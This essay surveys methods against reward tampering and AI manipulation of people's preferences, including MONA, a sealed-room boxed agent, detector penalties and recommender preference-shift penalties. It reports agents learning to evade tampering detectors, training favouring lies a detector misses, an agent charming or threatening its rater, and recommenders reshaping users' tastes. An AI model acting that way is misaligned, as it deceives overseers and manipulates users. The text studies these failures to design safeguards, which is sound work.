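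An agent trained with MONA can still outperform the person who supplies the approval. Suppose an expert can accurately estimate how well she would do after each possible action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on those estimates does at least as well as she would, because it always takes the action she rates highest. In 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA yet, because the possible harm from existing systems was limited and better monitoring seemed sufficient. They wanted researchers to study it before more capable systems made it necessary.

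Heath's study, an early test of less reliable approval, replaced the perfect approval in the camera grid with a score from two simple programs, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most versions were run only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval is safe, or whether longer training would make the agent more useful.

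### A sealed room

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed a boxed agent, which combines a short horizon with a physical barrier. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the agent's computer, gives the agent tasks and enters its rewards. The agent maximises only the reward it gets during the episode, which ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

The agent might be able to persuade the operator to send it money or start a copy of it on another computer. But the operator would have to leave the room to do either, and by then the agent could get no more reward from that episode. The agent therefore has no reason to gain power outside the room, provided that the room is sealed and the agent understands when the episode ends.

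It still has a reason to manipulate the operator while he is inside. Suppose he asks ten questions, and honest answers earn 0.7 each. The agent could instead use its first answer to charm him, which earns only 0.4 but raises his later scores to 0.8. The totals are

honest answers: 10 × 0.7 = 7

charming him first: 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6

If an episode had only one question, the agent would gain nothing by influencing the rater to reward later answers more highly, but it could still give an answer that sounded better than it was. It could also threaten the rater, since he can enter a reward before he leaves. Any effect on his opinions may last after he goes home, even though the agent gains nothing from that.

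The design also limits what the agent can do. A household assistant can't mop floors from inside a sealed room, though it could write a cleaning plan for someone else to follow. People would then have to judge whether the plan was good or had only impressed the operator.

### Penalties for detected tampering

A developer could also train a detector to recognise tampering and subtract reward whenever it finds some. Uesato and colleagues tried this with a standard agent in the apple task. They first checked the detector on a separate agent, where it flagged every episode that contained tampering. But the agent trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without triggering the detector.

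This can happen without any intention to hide. Suppose the assistant earns 0.6 for admitting that it couldn't reach the top shelf and 0.9 for a lie, with a penalty of 1 if a detector catches the lie. The detector catches one version of the lie half the time and another version 10% of the time. The average rewards are

honest answer: 0.6

first lie: 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4

second lie: 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

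When the developer penalizes lies that a detector catches, training makes those lies rarer and makes lies that the detector misses more common. The detector then catches fewer lies, so the developer may think that the penalty is working.

Penalties can still be useful. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested them in three settings, including a medical chat in which a small language model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Penalties could suppress such behaviour, but they could also teach the model to evade the monitor. The monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. In some cases, better designs returned the behaviour to its original level. The veto in the study of simulated users had a similar problem. It stopped a chatbot from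 lying about bookings but led it to talk users out of booking.

Removing the penalty doesn't guarantee openness either. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality only through its tone. The researchers think it did so because it already tended to avoid the subject before training.

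Developers can also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the finished model. The model then gets no reward for evading it. But if developers keep changing and retesting a model until it passes, they may select one whose tampering the detector misses. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with a method such as decoupled approval. Penalizing detected tampering discourages it, and the training method reduces the reward for tampering that the detector misses.

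| Method | Arrangement it blocks | Key assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback about other states | A staged scene or a temporary mood that inflates its own score | Few states are corrupt, and enough others provide information about them | More feedback, from varied situations |
| Quantilising | A rare trick with an unusually high score | Good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones | The agent gives up some of its best options |
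| Decoupled approval | An action that raises every score equally | The distortion doesn't depend on the question, and approval is accurate | People must judge actions that nobody took |
| Myopic training | Gradually narrowing a person's wants for later reward | The manipulation doesn't pay within the horizon | The agent neglects useful long-term work |
| Process-based feedback alone | Steps that raters recognise as bad | Raters can judge each step, and no hidden trick improves the final score | People must rate every step |
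| MONA | Set-ups that need several steps and that the overseer wouldn't approve | Approval comes from forecasts, and steps are small enough to judge | The agent misses good strategies that people don't understand |
| Boxed agent | Gaining power or arranging events outside the room | The room stays sealed until the episode ends | The agent can only advise, and can still manipulate the operator |
| Penalties | Tampering that the detector catches | The detector keeps working while the agent trains against it | The agent may learn concealment |

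## Which changes to a person's preferences count as tampering?

A cookery teacher, a doctor treating an addiction and a manipulator may all change what a person wants, and she may thank all of them. A safeguard that treats them alike will either allow manipulation or forbid teaching and treatment. According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Forbidding too much matters because influence can be the main reason to build a system, as Carroll and colleagues note of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, therefore distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation.

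Two cases in which a household assistant's owner ends up content can test the proposed dividing lines. In the first, the assistant teaches its owner to enjoy cooking. In the second, it teaches its owner to expect poor meals, by serving tinned food and remarking that a proper dinner is an extravagance.

### Same numbers, opposite verdicts

Suppose both owners would give their evenings the ratings below. The "programme" is the cooking lessons in one house and the tinned food in the other.

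| Owner's values | Usual dinner | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After the change | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Most people would approve of the lessons and object to the tinned food. A formula that uses only these numbers can't distinguish the two cases, because the numbers are the same in both houses. Carroll and colleagues make this argument with Bob, whom an AI turns into a conspiracy theorist, and the tired woman whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise. If the right answers differ, any single rule based on these numbers gets at least one of the two cases wrong.

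The eight objectives they compare illustrate the problem. Suppose an owner's values change after 10 evenings of the programme, and the assistant plans for 30.

| Objective | Whose values count | Programme | Usual dinner | Choice in both houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers on each evening | 21 | 18 | Programme |
| Final | Hers on the last evening | 27 | 18 | Programme |
| Initial | Hers on the first evening | 9 | 18 | Usual dinner |
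| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | 9 | 18 | Usual dinner |
| Constrained real-time | Hers on each evening, if the assistant doesn't change them | Not allowed | 18 | Usual dinner |
| Myopic | Hers tonight, for tonight only | 0.3 | 0.6 | Usual dinner |
| Privileged | Whichever the designers consider correct | 9 or 27 | 18 or 15 | Depends on the designers |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those she could come to have | 9 and 27 | 18 and 15 | Usual dinner |

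Designers could get both cases right by giving priority to the later values in one house and the earlier values in the other, but then they would be deciding for themselves which changes count as tampering. Carroll and colleagues think this works for simple examples but not for a social media system that can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

One objection is that the numbers leave out what matters, such as how the assistant caused the change. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on incomplete information, but they doubt that developers could get everything relevant from people and express it as rewards.

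### What she wanted at first

An assistant that judges outcomes by its owner's initial preferences gains nothing by teaching her to like tinned food. Everitt and Hutter's current-RF agents and Hibbard's fixed-time values work in roughly this way. Carroll and colleagues also compare the idea to the philosopher Derek Parfit's present-aim theory, which holds that a person's present aims should guide her actions.

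But such an assistant won't teach her to enjoy cooking either, and it may keep her from finding out that she likes it. Carroll and colleagues give an example based on the video game Overcooked, in which a robot and a human player run a kitchen together. The player likes delivering plates and doesn't care about onions, but doing either job makes her like it more. A robot that uses her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise their score, because she might start to enjoy onions and deliver fewer plates.

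Initial preferences can also be bad for the person who holds them. A therapy chatbot that learned its reward from a man who endorsed his own unhealthy thought patterns might keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

This rule also doesn't always protect the preferences it starts from. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that judges by this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his former ambition still counts in favour of writing.

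### What she wants afterwards

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) examines the criterion that a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgement. The criterion is clearest when people already know what they want or have a problem with self-control, but it is ambiguous when the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they later judge it.

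Both owners in the example are in that ambiguous position. Each approves of what happened to her, so a test based on later approval would permit the tinned food as well as the lessons.

Paul and Sunstein (2025) also argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the criterion is indeterminate for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. For example, an owner who became a passionate cook and one who took up the violin instead could both be glad of the change.

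The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a stricter test, which Carroll and colleagues describe: people should agree both before and after a nudge that it was beneficial. On the table's numbers, an owner who thought only of her present tastes would reject either programme beforehand. But Pettigrew lets people give some weight to the values they hold at other times. If she gives her later values a weight of w, she prefers the programme when

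9(1 − w) + 27w > 18(1 − w) + 15w

which means w above about 0.43. She might give a weight of 0.5 to the person she would be after learning to cook, and none to the person she would be after months of tinned food. The test would then separate the two cases, but only because her weights already did so. Carroll and colleagues note that it remains unclear how to choose such weights in practice, and that reassessing them at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

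Unambiguous desirability, the last objective in the table, extends Pettigrew's test to every set of values the person could come to have. The assistant's policy must be at least as good as doing nothing according to each set, including those that only manipulation would produce. If the assistant could have taught its owner to despise cooking, the lessons must also pass according to the values she would then have had, even though she will never hold them. For both Bob and the tired woman, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no other policy passes, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

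### What she would have wanted without the assistant

People's preferences also change without any help from AI, so a rule could allow those changes and object only to departures from them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, turned this into a check that developers could run before they deploy a recommender. A model learns from records of what users saw and chose, then predicts how their preferences would develop under the new recommender. The developers compare this prediction with "safe shifts", meaning changes they are fairly willing to trust. The distance between the two is

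D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t(safe)]

where x_t is the item a user chooses at time t, u_t is her preferences under the new recommender, and u_t(safe) is her preferences after a safe shift. Each product measures how much she would value the item. D is therefore large when she values what she gets mainly because the recommender has changed her.

Carroll and colleagues used two safe shifts, no change at all and the change that would result from seeing random content. In a simulation, they trained recommenders to score well by the preferences users would have under each safe shift and by the preferences users actually developed. Users whose tastes lay in certain regions behaved more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes into those regions.

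| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by giving people things they wouldn't originally have valued. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% but kept changes in users' preferences much closer to both safe shifts.

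These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used a learned model instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's score. For recommenders trained in the model's simulation, it estimated the unpenalised one's total across the three measures at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. In addition, the researchers deliberately built an environment that rewarded manipulation.

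The penalty treats the programmes in the two houses alike, because neither owner would have changed without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless policies. It can also allow harmful changes. If the owner would have drifted into living on crisps without an assistant, the method counts that drift as safe.

### Cutting the path through her tastes

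Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives give the agent no credit for what it gains by changing anything the designers have marked as delicate, which here would be the owner's tastes. The objectives don't penalise the change itself.

In a causal influence diagram, tonight's action can affect the owner's later satisfaction (the diamond) through either of two circles. The upper circle represents the kitchen, including its food and her cooking skill, and the lower one represents her tastes. The kitchen and her tastes also affect each other from one day to the next.

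Farquhar and colleagues erase the arrows into the lower circle from the action and from the kitchen. Her tastes still affect the kitchen and her satisfaction, but no path leads from the action through her tastes to the diamond. The assistant then values an action a at

U(S_a, Z_default)

where S_a is how the kitchen would develop after a, and Z_default is how her tastes would develop after some default action, such as serving the usual dinner.

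Designers can estimate Z_default by simulating her tastes under a trusted policy, applying a rule about how tastes usually drift, or assuming her tastes stay as they are today. Farquhar and colleagues consider the simulation the most principled. In their recommender experiment, it reduced drift only slightly more than the other two methods, and all three added less than 15% to the training time.

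With the numbers in the table, an assistant of this kind rejects both programmes by 18 to 9. But suppose that after ten evenings of lessons, the owner cooks dinners worth 0.7 by her old tastes. Over 60 evenings, the totals are

lessons: 10 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.7 = 38

usual dinner: 60 × 0.6 = 36

The assistant now has a reason to teach her. Tinned food is still worth 0.3 by her old tastes, so the assistant never gains from it. The method separates the two cases here by rewarding her skill. Using her initial preferences would also separate them on the same figures. But the method still gives the assistant no credit for her enjoyment, which was the point of the lessons.

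The result also depends on what the designers mark as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their recommender experiment, they protected users' tastes but not their loyalty, on the assumption that a system may earn loyalty through good service, though a chatbot can also earn it through flattery.

Even a well-chosen boundary doesn't rule out harmful side effects. Farquhar and colleagues compare a suitable delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not when somebody uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this way, since most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. But they also consider a user whose current world view happens to make radicalising content the most interesting to him, so a recommender would show it to him even with no incentive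 to change him.

### Permission in advance

One test is whether the person wants the change. An owner who asks for cooking lessons has agreed to it, but few owners would ask for worse dinners. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes a test of this kind, based on what people want their own preferences to be. If someone wants to like exercise more or gambling less, a recommender that helps her do so respects her autonomy. The usual reward functions can express such wishes only indirectly, so Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the transition from one set of preferences to another.

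This handles the standard version of the pair well. It would also allow tinned food for an owner who asked the assistant to wean her off restaurants to save for a house, which seems right.

However, people can change their minds after giving permission. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The rule doesn't settle which instruction has authority. Refusing would override what Alice wants now, but obeying would mean her advance instruction had little effect.

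The rule also prevents changes that a person would welcome but hasn't thought to request. Designers can't solve this problem by presuming permission, since many people would refuse. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

Asking for permission can change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences when someone asks about them. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. An assistant could similarly get its owner's permission for the tinned food by describing it as "simpler, cheaper evenings".

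An assistant could also change what its owner wants to want. Carroll and colleagues cite the economist David George, who argued in 2001 that people's second-order preferences usually stay the same when their ordinary ones change, so they can still serve as a standard for judging the change. He acknowledged that this fails if both change together. An assistant that converts its owner to a philosophy of low expectations changes both.

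### Through her reasons or around them

Another approach is to look at how the influence works. Philosophers have often described manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, an account Robert Noggle discusses in his *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the ethics of manipulation. By this standard, the assistant may explain why cooking is worthwhile but may not wear its owner down.

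Good teaching often doesn't work through reasons, though. Kanwal and Tran point to Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire through habituation, or repeated practice. Similarly, the owner probably comes to enjoy cooking because she has made a few good dinners and likes the smell of frying onions, not because an argument convinced her.

An agent can also manipulate people by giving them reasons. The assistant could truthfully tell its owner what a restaurant meal costs, how many families eat worse than she does and how quickly people get used to plain food. Each fact is a reason to be content with less, but the assistant misleads her by leaving out the good, cheap dinners it could make.

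A rule could instead forbid influence that the manipulator intends, but an AI system may influence people without any person having intended it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to evaluate such cases. Farquhar and colleagues offer a partial answer by treating influence as intentional if the agent has an incentive to control the thing it influences. Designers can analyse that incentive without knowing what the system is thinking. But an incentive doesn't make the influence bad. A cookery teacher who depends on repeat customers has an incentive to make people love cooking, and may still teach them well.

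People can't always tell when they are being manipulated. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites user research in which people saw some manipulative chatbot behaviours as ordinary help.

### Is there a neutral baseline?

Several of these tests compare the person with how she would have been if the assistant had done nothing. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. For example, a recommender has to put something at the top of the page.

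"Nothing" can also mean several things. If the owner had never bought an assistant, she might have lived on takeaways and come to love them. If she had bought one that only fetched what she ordered, her tastes might have stayed the same. If she had employed a housekeeper, she might have learned to cook by watching. The same lessons change her a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which of these cases is the baseline. Carroll and colleagues met this problem in their clickbait example, where they treated ordinary news as the default because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it. They call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

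They still use such baselines, and argue that designers can do useful work without a perfect one. People generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways, although they have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences are changing. The 2022 work on recommenders takes a similar approach. It flags changes that depart a long way from several reasonable standards, without defining which changes are good.

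Some changes count as tampering by almost any standard. Suppose an assistant secretly drugs its owner's food so that she enjoys it more. This is unacceptable by her initial preferences, by the permission she gave, by the reasons the assistant offered, and by the preferences she would have had without it, whether she would have ordered a takeaway or hired a housekeeper instead. It is acceptable only by her later preferences, which the drug produced. Designers can also prohibit lies, threats and secret drugging directly, without measuring how much anyone has changed.

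Such prohibitions don't cover an assistant that serves slightly worse dinners each month and says only true things about them. Designers could withhold reward for any change in the owner's tastes that she hasn't asked for. The assistant would then have no reason to lower her standards, even if nobody can say exactly when lower standards become a harm. But it would also have no reason to introduce her to cooking if she had never thought of trying it.
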